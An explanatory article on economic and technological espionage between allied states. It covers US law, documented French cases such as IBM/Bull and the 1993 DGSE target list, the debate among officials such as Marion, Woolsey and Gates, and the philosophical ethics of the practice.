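# Economic and Technological Espionage Between Allied States

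## What economic espionage between allies is, and how it comes to light

Economic espionage between allies occurs when one state, or someone acting for it, secretly collects trade secrets or technology from another state with which it has a defense treaty or a standing security partnership. In the late 1980s, for example, one American ally's intelligence service recruited agents in the European offices of three American computer and electronics firms. The agents were apparently stealing sensitive technical information for a struggling company from the ally's country, according to *Economic Espionage* (Cooper, 1996), a statement to the US Senate's intelligence committee by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

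The word "ally" covers more than treaty partners. Israel and the Gulf states have no mutual defense treaty with the United States, but they have standing security partnerships with it, and the same questions arise.

Economic intelligence is a broader term than economic espionage. It covers anything a government learns, openly or secretly, about foreign economies, trade policy, contracts or technology for any official use. The vast majority of it comes legally from open sources, according to *Operations Security*, a 1996 American security handbook. Industrial espionage is theft by one company from another without state involvement. Official documents do not always follow these definitions. When Congress ordered a report on the subject in 1994, it used "industrial espionage" to mean spying by a foreign government, or by a company with a government's direct help. The National Counterintelligence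 Center, an American office for finding and stopping foreign spies, responded with the *Annual Report to Congress on Foreign Economic Collection and Industrial Espionage* (1995).

People often confuse three activities that differ in who uses the result. A government may spy on an ally's trade policy so that its ministers and officials know how far the ally's negotiators will go on a tariff. It may also steal an ally's technology for its own use, mostly in weapons. Cooper, who identified countries by letter, reported that the American authorities caught several citizens of "Country A" stealing technology for making artillery gun tubes. Finally, an intelligence service may steal for a company, as in the case of the three electronics firms.

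In practice, theft for the state and theft for a company overlap. The ally that recruited those agents, Cooper's "Country B", wanted to make its own arms but bought too few of them to keep its factories going, so it had to export. A stolen American design gave it a better weapon and a better product to sell. Bellaby (2023), in *The Ethics of Economic Espionage*, instead separates collection that informs or reassures leaders from collection that they then use for some policy. On that view, help for a trade negotiator belongs with help for a company, because in both cases somebody else has to lose. *Counter Economic Espionage* reproduces a US Attorney General's definition that puts economic policy information, company secrets and critical technologies under one heading.

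The distinctions matter because the US government has used them to describe its own conduct. According to the *Annual Report*, collecting foreign companies' secrets and handing them to American firms is "against US policy". That wording does not rule out spying on an ally's trade ministry, or on a foreign company when the government keeps the result.

### The Economic Espionage Act of 1996

The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021) makes it a crime to knowingly steal, copy or receive a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, a "foreign instrumentality" or a foreign agent. No company has to benefit, so the offense covers stealing a trade secret for a foreign army. It may not cover stealing one for a foreign manufacturer.

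A manufacturer counts as an instrumentality only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls or directs it. *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, a U.S. Department of Justice guidance note for prosecutors, adds that the test is whether the government directs the company's activities in practice, so a majority state shareholding is not conclusive. If prosecutors cannot show that direction, they can still charge ordinary theft of trade secrets, which carries up to ten years in prison instead of the fifteen for economic espionage.

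"Benefit" also has a broad meaning, which includes strategic, tactical or reputational advantage. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains that the defendant need only have intended the benefit, even if it never arrived. A conviction therefore establishes what the defendant intended or knew, but not whether anyone benefited.

The Act probably doesn't cover two kinds of allied spying. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), a trade secret must derive economic value from being unknown to others who could profit from it, and a trade ministry's negotiating brief is hard to fit into that definition. The Act also applies to conduct abroad only if the offender is American or an act furthering the crime took place in the United States. An allied service that reads an American firm's messages from its own territory may therefore have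 committed no offense that an American court can try.

The first indictment under the Act's economic espionage provision, which covers theft of trade secrets to benefit a foreign state, involved an ally, Japan. In May 2001 a grand jury in Cleveland indicted two scientists over DNA samples and cell-line materials missing from an Alzheimer's laboratory at the Cleveland Clinic Foundation. According to the U.S. Attorney for the Northern District of Ohio's *First Foreign Economic Espionage Indictment* (2001), the alleged beneficiary was RIKEN, a research institute that received over 94 percent of its operating funds from the Japanese government. One of the scientists had already left for a post at RIKEN, and the United States asked Japan to extradite him.

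In *Japan v. X*, decided in 2004, the Tokyo High Court refused extradition. The scientist admitted taking the materials but said they belonged to him. The judges were persuaded that he had removed some and destroyed others merely to annoy a junior colleague, and they saw no probable cause to think he meant to benefit RIKEN or knew that he would. The case therefore failed because the court did not find a sufficient link to a foreign state, although the removal was undisputed. In the United States, the other scientist pleaded guilty to perjury and was fined $500, and prosecutors dropped the remaining charges. However, the judges sat in the country of the alleged beneficiary, and the American evidence was never tested at trial.

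### How allied services collect

A handful of services recur in the public record:

- The DGSE, or General Directorate for External Security, is France's foreign intelligence service.
- The BND, or Federal Intelligence Service, is Germany's.
- LAKAM, the Scientific Affairs Liaison Bureau of Israel's defense ministry, collected technology abroad.
- The CIA is the main American foreign intelligence agency and recruits human sources.
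- The NSA, or National Security Agency, does American signals intelligence, which means intercepting communications and other electronic signals.

Most of their methods are older than the technology they are used to steal. The best source is a trusted person inside the company, and according to the *Annual Report* that person need not be senior. Secretaries, computer operators and maintenance staff often see as much as managers do, and their lower pay can make them easier to recruit. A government can also place its own people in foreign companies. The *Annual Report* mentions an unnamed country that sent interns abroad as an alternative to military service, often with orders to collect business and technical information. Nolan's *French Espionage* describes a French program of this kind that required engineers at foreign companies to file monthly reports on the technologies and manufacturing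 processes around them. Nolan ran a consulting firm that sold counterintelligence training, which is a reason to treat the more sweeping passages with caution.

Some hotel operators let intelligence officers into business travelers' rooms to search their luggage and copy or take what is useful, a practice known as a "bag op". Intelligence services also intercept communications. This could be easy in the mid-1990s because about half of overseas telecommunications traffic was fax and governments owned many telephone companies. The *Annual Report* attributed the largest part of American companies' losses to interception and computer intrusion combined.

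Joint projects give allies access that an adversary seldom gets. When two governments develop something together, the foreign partner commonly asks to station a liaison officer at the site. According to *Operations Security*, several allied nations used these posts as cover for intelligence officers, who collected what they could about the facility and carried restricted data out of it. The *Annual Report* says more generally that allies sometimes collect sensitive information more easily than military rivals do, because they have so much legitimate access.

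### What each kind of evidence can prove

In rough order from strongest to weakest, the public evidence about economic espionage between allies consists of court records, leaked internal documents, parliamentary inquiries, official threat reports, the memoirs and interviews of retired officials, and anonymous briefings.

Court records rank first as evidence because somebody has tested them, but they prove only what the court decided or the defendant admitted. Marc Goldberg, a French engineer at a small California software company, pleaded guilty in 1991 to two felony counts after copying its source code. Nolan links Goldberg to the French government through the foreign ministry program that had sent him to America. The French consulate in San Francisco denied that the government was involved. Goldberg's plea establishes the theft but doesn't show who, if anyone, ordered it.

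A court case that follows an accusation of espionage may be decided on a different question. In the 1980s Recon/Optical, an Illinois firm building an aerial reconnaissance system for the Israeli air force, accused Israel of trying to obtain its camera secrets. An Israeli embassy spokesman, quoted in JTA's *Israeli Official Denies Israel Tried to Gain Secret Technological Information*, called the affair "only an argument between a supplier and an orderer". The appeal court ruled for Israel in *Recon/Optical, Inc. v. Government of Israel* (Second Circuit, 1987), but only on whether Israel could draw $21.5 million on a letter of credit. It decided nothing about the camera secrets, so the ruling neither supports nor refutes the accusation.

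Leaked internal documents, if genuine, show what an intelligence service wanted, even without a confession. A tasking list, such as the French one that became public in 1993, sets out the information that collectors should try to get. The list proves interest but not theft, because a service can ask for a satellite design and never obtain it. A list of selectors, the phone numbers or email addresses that an interception system searches for, is stronger evidence because it suggests that the search was under way, although the system may have caught nothing of value.

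A proven theft also does not show that a company gained from it. The company still has to understand the stolen material, build something from it and sell the result, and it might have developed the same thing without the theft. *Operations Security* cites a 1984 warning about Japanese computer companies by William Casey, then head of the CIA, and notes that Japan's share of the semiconductor market rose from 27 percent at that time to 50 percent by 1989, but it does not link the rise to stolen secrets. GAO's *Economic Espionage*, an earlier testimony subtitled *The Threat to U.S. Industry*, credited French, Israeli and Soviet spying with saving those countries billions of dollars in research. Yet the *Annual Report* acknowledged in 1995 that the government had no formal mechanism for measuring losses and that companies' own figures were ad hoc, so figures in the billions are best read as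 guesses.

Parliamentary inquiries can question officials in public and sometimes read files. The value of their findings depends on whether they could compel witnesses and what the intelligence services let them see. Party and electoral interests may also influence members' conclusions.

Official threat reports draw on secret files that outsiders cannot check, so their exact wording matters. Cooper's statement includes some items that intelligence agencies had "determined", others that they "suspected", and several that establish only that someone investigated. The country names are also missing. The Federation of American Scientists posted a copy of GAO's *Economic Espionage* (1996) online with a note that Country A was rumored to be Israel and Country B France, and these rumors may well be right.

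Such reports also repeat one another. The handbook *Operations Security* took its account of collection methods from the National Counterintelligence Center, whose *Annual Report* had adapted its own from a 1993 interagency study. The two documents therefore count as one source on collection methods. The handbook also called much of the press evidence on economic espionage "anecdotal and repetitive".

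Retired officials can be frank about policy. Pierre Marion, a former head of the DGSE whom Nolan quotes, called this kind of spying essential for France and said of France and the United States that "while we are allies in defense matters, we are also economic competitors". Such an admission carries weight because it embarrasses the speaker's own country. Retired officials are less reliable about particular operations because of faulty memory and vanity. Anonymous briefings are the least reliable source, since the reader can check neither the document nor the motive.

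### Why only some operations become known

Counts of allied espionage include only operations that somebody exposed, and exposure is far from random. Interception may leave no trace. A company that discovers a theft has good reasons to keep quiet, because the news can hurt its share price and its customers' confidence. Cases that reach the government may not become public either. The *Annual Report* named countries only in its classified version, to protect sources and foreign relations, and prosecutors still need approval from senior Justice Department officials to bring an economic espionage charge.

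Counterintelligence services also find more where they look more. The *Annual Report* noted that American investigators had years of experience with old adversaries but not with friendly countries, and several policymakers complained to the Center that they knew too little about these countries' activities. A state's absence from the public record may mean that it does not spy on its allies, that it does so carefully, or that nobody has checked. The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to which ally spies most. Known cases probably also overrepresent the use of information for economic advantage, which Bellaby observes in many of them. Such use creates a loser who might notice and complain, but when a minister quietly reads an ally's negotiating position, there is no such victim.

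When an operation becomes public, it is often because the publicity benefits someone. Threat reports come from agencies whose budgets depend on the threat, and the *Annual Report* itself advised that work on these newer targets would probably need more resources. Governments can also use accusations for commercial advantage. The *Annual Report* describes campaigns in which foreign governments portrayed American companies as spies to scare away customers, sometimes without tangible evidence.

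A recent case shows how hard it can be to separate a disclosure from its political use. In June 2026 several outlets, citing an anonymous source in the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, reported that the Pentagon had moved Israel into its highest category of counterintelligence threat. The American government denied it, and Israel called the reports "completely false". In DW's *Is Israel spying on US?* (2026), the German intelligence expert Erich Schmidt-Eenboom was convinced that Washington had approved the leak. In his view, it gave President Trump a way to press Israel over the wars in Iran and Lebanon without cutting military aid before the November elections, whether or not the information was true. He gave no document to support this reading.

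## Four views on spying on allies for technology

Officials and philosophers disagree about whether a state may spy on its allies for technology. Pierre Marion, the former DGSE head, regarded a defense partner's companies as fair targets. American intelligence chiefs defended spying on allied governments and on companies that paid bribes, but refused to steal for American business. Some European leaders have rejected all spying between allies. Some people in the US Senate and French industry thought that agencies and businesses with something to gain had exaggerated the problem. This last view is about the size of the problem, so it is compatible with any of the other three.

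Many of these arguments came up on August 5, 1993, at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's first public hearing on economic intelligence. The transcript, *Economic Intelligence* (1994), contains testimony from two Boeing executives, from the business consultant Thomas Faught, and from Mark Lowenthal, a congressional researcher and former senior State Department intelligence official.

### Allies in defense, rivals in trade

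Marion had spent ten years as the North American representative of Aérospatiale, a state-owned French aerospace manufacturer, before President Mitterrand put him in charge of the foreign intelligence service in 1981. He held the post until November 1982. In the obituary *Décès de Pierre Marion, premier directeur de la DGSE*, Guisnel (2010) credits him with committing the service to economic espionage for French companies, a practice that his next two successors continued.

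Marion's remark that allies are also economic competitors reflects a narrow view of alliances, in which countries promise to help each other in war but not to stop competing economically. In the same remark, which *French Espionage* quotes without giving its source, he described spying on the United States and others as a way for France "to keep abreast of international commerce and technology".

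The idea had American supporters too. Bellaby quotes Stansfield Turner, a former CIA director, who said that America "would have no compunction about stealing military secrets" to build better weapons. Turner asked why America should hesitate to steal economic secrets if economic strength is now as vital to security as military power.

Senator Dennis DeConcini, who chaired the 1993 hearing, agreed that the CIA should not penetrate foreign firms for their American competitors, partly because other countries might retaliate. But he asked why American agencies should be more reluctant than foreign ones to pass on useful information: "If other countries are doing it, why put ourselves at that disadvantage?"

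Lowenthal opposed such help but reminded the senators that the United States had once gained from the same practice. In the late 18th century, Britain banned the export of textile machine drawings and the emigration of textile workers, while Americans offered bounties for the information. Samuel Slater, a British textile worker, memorized the plans, left Britain in 1789 and set up a mill in Rhode Island. Lowenthal expected advanced states to remain targets of less advanced ones.

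Senator Howard Metzenbaum of Ohio objected on practical grounds, asking whether American agents who learned something valuable to carmakers or steel companies would tell the largest firm, the top two or three, or all of them. He also expected agents to drop hints at cocktail parties. Lowenthal added that a "U.S. company" was hard to define, since Ford owned a British subsidiary and General Motors had joint ventures with foreign carmakers. And the government would expect something in return for the information, which could mean more control over industry.

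This objection has less force in France. According to *French Espionage*, the French state owned 60 percent of Thomson, a large electronics group. That stake made Thomson an obvious recipient for stolen electronics secrets. Lowenthal himself acknowledged that other countries' economies allowed much greater government control. The difficulty of choosing which company to help is therefore a good reason for the United States to abstain, but it doesn't refute Marion's argument.

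DeConcini asked John Hayden, a Boeing vice president, to imagine that American interception had picked up an advanced technology that Airbus was building into its aircraft. Hayden said he would be "reluctant to accept it" because technology dates quickly and Airbus would have earned its breakthrough with its own money. He did, however, want to know if Airbus had stolen from Boeing.

However, Boeing was the largest American exporter and had much to lose from retaliation. Weaker firms may have felt differently. Lowenthal recalled a speech at which business executives stood up and screamed at him because they thought their taxes entitled them to secret intelligence. In his experience, the demand came especially from software companies and smaller manufacturers.

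### Governments and bribes, but not trade secrets

Robert Gates, who ran the CIA from 1991 to 1993, said that his agency would spy for its country but not for General Motors, as DeConcini paraphrased him at the hearing. American officials have defended that distinction ever since. Gates did accept a duty to warn American firms when a foreign service was targeting them.

His successor, James Woolsey, gave the fullest defense of this position at a press briefing in March 2000, after a report to the European Parliament on American interception had angered many Europeans. In *Intelligence Gathering and Democracies*, Woolsey (2000) gave three reasons for spying on foreign companies. Some companies helped countries such as Iraq and Serbia evade sanctions. Some secretly sold dual-use goods, such as chemicals used in fertilizer or weapons. Others bribed foreign officials to win contracts, which American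 law forbade American companies to do.

Ten days later Woolsey published a much blunter article, "Why We Spy on Our Allies", in The Wall Street Journal. *Ex-CIA chief on Echelon* (McCullagh, 2000) reproduces the full text. "Yes, my continental European friends, we have spied on you," Woolsey wrote, because "you bribe". He considered European governments complicit because several still let companies deduct bribes from their taxes.

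Woolsey also said that the CIA gave the information to the State Department, which sent an ambassador or another senior official to confront the government whose official was taking the bribe. That government might then award the contract on merit, or split it. Nobody told the American bidder, and if it won, it did not know why. On this account, the spying restored fair competition after someone else had undermined it with bribery.

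American companies still gained from it. The Moscow Times' *CIA Spotlights Bribery* reported an interview in which Woolsey, while he was director, referred to American corporations that had benefited. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the French Expelled Those Five Americans* described a French grievance that American prying had cost France several billion dollars in contracts. Woolsey would answer that nobody is entitled to a contract won by bribery. That is persuasive where the bribery was real, but outsiders can seldom check the intelligence.

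Woolsey's reasons for leaving foreign technology alone were mostly practical. "Most European technology just isn't worth our stealing," he wrote. At the briefing he added that there were too few analysts to have them work on secrets they couldn't give to anybody, and that no one knew what counted as an American corporation. He also could not rule out that technical information, once it had circulated inside the government, might be used for a government purpose such as a trade dispute.

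*The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026) argues that the practical reasons for the American ban have lapsed. In its account, the ban made sense while most technology important to national security emerged under government auspices, and while the United States led in so many fields that it had more to lose than to gain by legitimizing commercial spying. The essay contends that national security now depends increasingly on private companies. That reasoning leads to Marion's conclusion when applied to an ally with better technology.

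### No spying among friends

In 2018 Austrian media reported that Germany's BND had targeted nearly 2,000 phone numbers and other connections in Austria between 1999 and 2006, including those of ministries and most major companies and banks. Austria's president, Alexander Van der Bellen, responded, "spying among friendly states is not just unusual and unwanted. It is unacceptable", according to the Associated Press' *Austria seeks explanation from Germany about spying reports*. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, had said much the same in 2013 about American surveillance of her phone.

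Their case is about trust. A friendly government can ask for what it wants to know, and if it spies instead, its partner has reason to doubt what it says afterward. Bellaby observes that persistent economic espionage may also weaken military alliances and trade coalitions. A complete ban is also easier to apply than the American rule, because the victim doesn't have to prove what anyone did with the information. For example, the Austrian chancellor, Sebastian Kurz, asked Germany whom it had spied on and when it had stopped, and requested that it delete any stored data.

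The main embarrassment for the ban is how those who endorse it behave. Most of the alleged spying on Austria took place before Merkel became chancellor, but Kurz said an earlier Austrian investigation had reached no conclusions because Germany did not cooperate. In France, Prime Minister Jean-Marc Ayrault said he was "deeply shocked" in 2013 by reports of American surveillance. Mediapart reported that Bernard Squarcini, who had run French domestic intelligence until the year before, was amazed at Ayrault's naiveté. Squarcini said that France spied on the United States too, and that one would almost think politicians never read their own services' reports.

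Leaders' hypocrisy makes their public support for a moral rule poor evidence of what their intelligence services are doing, but it doesn't make the rule wrong.

### An inflated problem

Metzenbaum criticized the proposal that American agencies should spy on foreign firms. He suspected that intelligence officials expected budget cuts after the Cold War and were looking for new work. He had "no problem at all" with protecting American firms, but he thought the CIA had exaggerated how badly they were suffering.

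Lowenthal cited a survey in which the 32 largest companies reported losing information worth $1.8 billion in 1992, or about 0.03 percent of a $6 trillion economy. Seventy percent of the cases did not involve foreign economic espionage, and more than half involved current or former employees. The survey covered too few companies to give a national total, and a loss that is trivial for the economy can still ruin a firm. But the results suggest that counting ordinary theft could easily inflate estimates of foreign spying.

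He also complained of "echo", the intelligence term for a story that seems better established each time somebody repeats it. Richard Blay, Boeing's security director, had tried to check one such story. A recent book, *Friendly Spies*, described a French listening operation in Everett, Washington, that monitored test flights of the Boeing 747-400. Blay asked the intelligence agencies whether this was true, and they were not sure.

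Hayden told the committee that no agency had ever notified Boeing that it was a target, and wondered whether "we are chasing an illusion". Senator John Warner then held up the French tasking list, which gave Boeing's civil aircraft top priority. Hayden had seen the list and called it troubling. He now said that the agencies had contacted Boeing about a week before it appeared in the press. He still rated the threat to American industry at perhaps two out of ten. The other witnesses declined to give a number.

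The list had already drawn a similar accusation of exaggeration in France. General Bernard Nicolas, a spokesman for French aerospace manufacturers, said the Americans had reached "new heights of ridicule" and were using espionage as a pretext to attack the Paris air show. Hughes Aircraft had just withdrawn from the show after a CIA warning. The Christian Science Monitor's *French Riled by US Claims Of Industrial Espionage* also quoted French officials who thought the CIA needed new enemies to protect its budget. They noted that the leak came days before the US Army was to choose between a Franco-German training helicopter and an American one.

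According to Doyle (1993), in *French spies shop for trade secrets*, Hughes may also have had a grudge, since it had recently lost a $258 million satellite contract to the French. The American embassy denied any attempt at sabotage and pointed out that more than 200 other American firms would be exhibiting.

All this gives Americans a motive for publicizing the list, but it does not make the list false. Doyle found that the French government had not challenged its authenticity and that officials dismissed it as "old news". The attention to France could also have distracted from spying by others. An unnamed former head of a European intelligence agency told Doyle that Germany, Britain and Sweden had the most effective commercial spy networks, and that their agents were rarely caught. He offered no proof, but if he was right, officials had exaggerated France's role and the public had underestimated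 the role of the other three countries.

### The ethics of economic espionage

Philosophers have written little on the subject. The most developed account is *Spying through a Glass Darkly* (2022) by the Oxford philosopher Cécile Fabre, which defends some espionage on moral grounds. Fabre (2024) summarizes its thesis in *Espionage, Ethics, and Law*, writing that spying is justified only to thwart violations of fundamental moral rights, meaning rights to the freedoms and resources people need to flourish. It must also be necessary, effective and proportionate. In her example, a country fighting an unjust aggressor may steal secrets from the companies that supply the aggressor's weapons and computer systems. But she rejects spying for "the naked pursuit of economic interests".

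Bellaby thinks even this allows too much. When a state steals secrets to give its own companies an edge, their rivals' losses spread to workers, suppliers and investors, and to people who depend on them, none of whom did anything to become legitimate targets. The doctrine of double effect can excuse harm that is an unintended side effect and is proportionate to the good achieved. Bellaby argues that it does not apply here, because the rivals' losses are the means by which the state's companies gain.

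Bellaby illustrates this with two countries, Blue and Red, that buy oil from the same company when supplies are short. Blue steals secrets that let it force down the price it pays and take more of the oil, so Red's citizens go without. Markets often hurt people too, but he sees a moral difference between letting a rival fail and causing its failure by theft.

In *Reply to Critics*, Fabre largely agrees about competitive advantage, but she still defends spying that helps a country resist an aggressor without damaging infrastructure that innocent people depend on. She says that whether economic espionage usually does more harm than good is an empirical question that, to her knowledge, nobody has investigated carefully enough. Bellaby's argument is also weaker where the victim loses little from the theft.

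Neither philosopher's argument depends on whether the target is an ally. Fabre's test would permit spying on an allied company that secretly supplied an aggressor's weapons program. Woolsey would approve of that operation, but Van der Bellen's rule would forbid it. Marion's purpose fails Fabre's test unless one accepts Turner's claim that prosperity is a matter of security. Even then, Bellaby could reply that the ally's workers need their jobs just as much. Bribery is harder to judge as a reason for spying, because a corrupt radar contract wastes public money but may not threaten anyone's fundamental rights.

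### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Several of these disputes depend on facts. Woolsey's distinction matters less the more often companies profit from what the government collects. Whether Metzenbaum's suspicion is justified depends on how much of the evidence is neither repetition nor guesswork.

The 1993 witnesses had little faith in quiet diplomacy. Faught did not expect a complaint to a foreign ministry to work, and Lowenthal thought officials would merely pretend to be shocked. Lowenthal preferred public embarrassment, and believed that Hughes's withdrawal from the air show had stung the French. Hayden opposed retaliation in kind. If neither promises nor embarrassment restrains other governments, one that follows Van der Bellen's rule may be the only one to stop spying.

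Marion's argument also depends on stolen technology staying in friendly hands. An American company that loses a sale to a French one suffers commercial harm. But if the thief's government or companies pass the technology to an adversary, the theft weakens the allies' shared defense.

AI may change the calculation again. Faught told the senators that a foreign firm that copied an American nuclear reactor would probably be 12 years behind by the time it reached the market. But someone who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model as soon as they have suitable computers. An army and a bank may also use the same model, which makes it harder to separate defense from trade, as Marion did, or the country from its companies, as Gates did. Allied governments can often buy access to such a model, so it is uncertain whether they would want it badly enough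 to steal it.

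## French operations against American and European companies

The DGSE, France's foreign intelligence service, spied on foreign companies and passed their business and technical secrets to French ones. *France spied on commercial rivals* (Karacs, 1996) reports that Claude Silberzahn, who ran the service from 1989 to 1993, admitted this on German television in January 1996. He refused to give details, so his admission establishes the policy but not what happened in any single case. The evidence on individual cases comes from American officials, a leaked list of targets and one guilty plea. It shows fairly well that American companies lost secrets, but it is much weaker on what French companies gained from them.

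### Why the French state spied for companies

Nolan's *French Espionage* traces the program to President Charles de Gaulle, who authorized aggressive collection of economic and technological intelligence in the 1960s to make French industry more competitive. France had coveted American technology since President Kennedy withheld details of the American rocket program from de Gaulle, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing Called A Target Of French Spy Effort* (1993). The French also feared more broadly that American corporations would overrun the country, a fear Doyle connects with Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber's book *The American Challenge*.

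Nolan then writes, incorrectly, that "Service 7" of the DGSE took over the work in 1968 at the instigation of President Mitterrand. Mitterrand became president only in 1981, and the DGSE did not replace the SDECE (External Documentation and Counterespionage Service) until 1982. Time's *When Friends Become Moles* (1990) reports a more plausible account from American officials, who said Service 7 of French intelligence had spied on foreign business executives since the late 1960s. If that is right, the program began under the SDECE and the DGSE inherited it. Marion, the DGSE's first director, then gave it a larger role.

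Silberzahn justified the practice by pointing to state ownership, which implied that a secret passed to a state-owned firm in effect stayed within the state. He said the French state was an entrepreneur as well as a lawmaker, and that for decades it had used its intelligence service "to furnish its commercial companies".

The service also passed on commercial information. *Corporate Targets* (1991), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes an American sales team that went to Paris around 1980 to offer Air France a device for improving its planes' performance. Only five copies existed of the document describing the device, its costs and the team's negotiating strategy. An Air France official asked questions that showed he knew its contents, then admitted having read it. Notes on his copy showed that it had been made from the American team leader's copy. The American company's security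 director said that a hotel maid working for French intelligence had taken the document while the team leader was out for the evening, copied it and put it back. Air France did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

A former DGSE director described a larger operation of the same sort. When a French company was competing to sell fighter jets to India, the service compiled a secret dossier on the American and Soviet bids, according to the General Accounting Office's 1992 testimony. The French negotiators reportedly used it to win a billion-dollar contract. A company can use a rival's price immediately, but its engineers may need years to build something from a stolen design.

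### IBM, Texas Instruments and Corning

In 1990 the French magazine L'Express reported that the DGSE had recruited employees in the European branches of IBM, Texas Instruments and other American electronics companies. American officials told Time that the service was passing research and marketing secrets to Compagnie des Machines Bull, a struggling computer maker largely owned by the French state. American agents had found the evidence in late 1989. Time reported that a joint FBI and CIA team went to Paris to tell the French government, and that the companies fired the employees.

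The following year, The Wall Street Journal reported that an official at the Texas Instruments site near Nice, the headquarters of the company's European computer and semiconductor operations, had given French intelligence unusually sensitive technical information, which then went to Bull. Two American officials confirmed this to the newspaper, and one said that similar material had gone from IBM to Bull. According to L'Express, FBI agents confronted French employees of Texas Instruments and IBM when they visited the United States. Some denied everything until the agents told them exactly what they had handed over and where they were due to meet their handlers.

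Recruiting such people may not have been difficult. The security director of another American company said that French intelligence officers regularly visited its French employees, especially those who had served in the military. The officers appealed to their patriotism and asked about business plans and research projects.

This is the best-supported French case. Officials confirmed the main points, employees reportedly confessed, and the General Accounting Office's 1996 account of agents in three American firms seems to describe the same ring. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the two governments settled the IBM matter with a "gentlemen's agreement" in which France pledged not to do it again. That pledge suggests the spying did happen. But no court examined the allegations, and the accounts differ. The Monitor put the French agents in IBM plants in the United States, while the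 others put them in Europe. Nolan goes further than the others and writes that the French government had publicly acknowledged its operations on Bull's behalf. The French Embassy had declined to comment on both cases.

There is less evidence about the case of Corning, an American maker of optical fiber. According to the 1992 testimony, a French national working for Corning in France sold the DGSE trade secrets about the company's latest fiber, and the service allegedly gave them to a French competitor. The testimony gives few other details and names neither the seller nor the competitor. Its account comes from published material, so it does not independently confirm the press reports.

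It is unclear whether Bull benefited from the espionage against IBM. The company repeatedly denied any part in it and said that its management knew of no data passed to Bull. According to the 1992 testimony, the stolen material concerned IBM's next personal computer, but none of these accounts identifies a Bull product based on it. Whatever Bull received was not enough to rescue it. The French state gave the company 2 billion francs of new capital in 1991 and another 2 billion in 1992, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. Bull also signed a long-term agreement with IBM and bought the computer division of another American firm, Zenith. Stolen secrets may have saved Bull some research costs, but the money and technology it acquired openly are far easier to trace.

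### The 1993 list of targets

In the spring of 1993, someone anonymously mailed a French-language document to several news organizations and American government offices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Plans to Crack Down on Economic Spies*. The 21-page document was unsigned, undated and stamped "Defense Confidential", and its contents suggested that it dated from mid-1989 or 1990. Doyle attributes it to an economics, science and technology unit of the DGSE.

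The document rated its targets from one to three, with one being the most important. The examples below come from Nolan's extracts, except for the entry on Boeing's civil aircraft, which Senator Warner read out at the 1993 hearing of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

| Priority | Target | Information wanted |
|---|---|---|
| One | Boeing (civil aircraft) | Sales activity, production capacity, current technical problems |
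| One | General Dynamics | Atlas/Centaur launchers competing with Ariane, the French-led European rocket |
| One | Hughes Aircraft | Telecommunications, weather and probe satellites |
| One | Lockheed | Missile defense, Milstar military satellites, shuttle tiles |
| Two | Aerojet General | Solid and liquid rocket propellants, satellite sensors |
| Two | Textron Defense Systems | Re-entry vehicles |
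| Three | Boeing Aerospace | Space station |

The Seattle Times observed that top priority generally went to American companies that competed with state-controlled French ones. Boeing's two entries fit this pattern, because its airliners competed with Airbus while its space station work had no comparable French rival. Other entries have more to do with weapons than with sales. The document also lists the instructions given to American trade negotiators as a target, and describes them as useful even after the meetings had ended. It therefore covered trade policy, military technology and help for companies together, apparently without treating them as separate activities.

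Some entries were about people. For high-definition television, the authors wanted the names of the companies and officials involved, which is what an intelligence officer would need before recruiting anyone. For Citibank, Goldman Sachs and other financial firms, they wanted investment plans in Europe and suggested paying attention to lawyers and consultants. (American agencies had such lists too: Mediapart's *Revealed massive US industrial espionage against France* describes an NSA one from 2002 on the French economy.)

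Doyle reported that the document also showed French espionage against Westland, a British helicopter manufacturer. The entries he quotes are slightly less direct, because Westland appears in them as a partner of the American targets, Bell and Sikorsky. They are requests for information about the two companies' commercial strategies with Westland, including Sikorsky's plans for entering the European market. The French would still have learned Westland's plans, and French helicopter makers competed with it.

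News reports differed on how many companies the CIA warned. The Los Angeles Times' *Hughes Cancels Plans to Participate in Air Show* put the number at 49, and Tech Monitor put it at more than 70. Both are probably right, because the document named 49 high-technology companies and 24 financial institutions, 73 in all, and Tech Monitor's figure included financial companies. The document also named six government agencies.

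Hughes was one of the 49. Its chairman, Michael Armstrong, withdrew the company from the Paris Air Show about ten days after the CIA briefed him, although he said somebody still had to verify the documents. Hughes officials had heard that one item was the HS601, a communications satellite. The company had just lost its Arab satellite contract to French competitors, and Doyle's *Business spy war erupts between US and France* reported that Armstrong called the CIA's warning "the last straw". Aviation Week (1993) described espionage as "a factor" in the withdrawal, which seems about right.

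The document is very probably authentic. Two senior American officials told The Seattle Times that they believed it was genuine, and Senator DeConcini said at the hearing that its French intelligence origin had been confirmed. French officials changed their account over the spring. An embassy spokesman first said that nothing in the document indicated that French government offices had released it. A French spokesperson then said that the facts were "out of date", which is hard to reconcile with a forgery. In June the embassy called the affair an old intelligence case that the two governments had resolved years before.

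At least 12 of the 49 companies suspected that the French had targeted them. Some had lost documents in France under suspicious circumstances, and others suspected French customers, colleagues or employees. American intelligence sources also told Doyle that France had recalled two officials within the previous nine weeks, after the FBI caught them seeking secrets of the V-22 Osprey. This experimental aircraft, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, was a top priority in the document. If the sources were right, the instructions were not as out of date as Paris maintained. However, the sources were anonymous, and diplomatic recalls leave no court file that could confirm their account.

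Vincent Cannistraro, a retired senior CIA official, thought the two men could have obtained the information legally. He said most of what the DGSE did in America was "mindless" because trade publications already contained almost all of the information. The Seattle Times disagreed, judging that most of the items would require covert work. Trade publications would certainly have described the V-22, but they are very unlikely to have printed Bell's sales strategy.

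### Marc Goldberg and Renaissance Software

The only guilty plea came from a much smaller case at Renaissance Software, a firm of just over twenty people in Palo Alto, California, that made risk-management software for banks and trading floors. In late June 1990, Marc Goldberg, a French engineer there, announced that he would leave in mid-July and go home. Nolan describes what followed.

Goldberg had never worked late, but after resigning he began coming back to the office in the evenings. On Saturday, July 7, the company's president, Patrick Barkhordarian, set its computers to record what each user did and locked its tapes in a room. Goldberg came in on Sunday, copied the company's source code to tape with eight commands, and photocopied a pile of confidential papers, almost none of which concerned his work.

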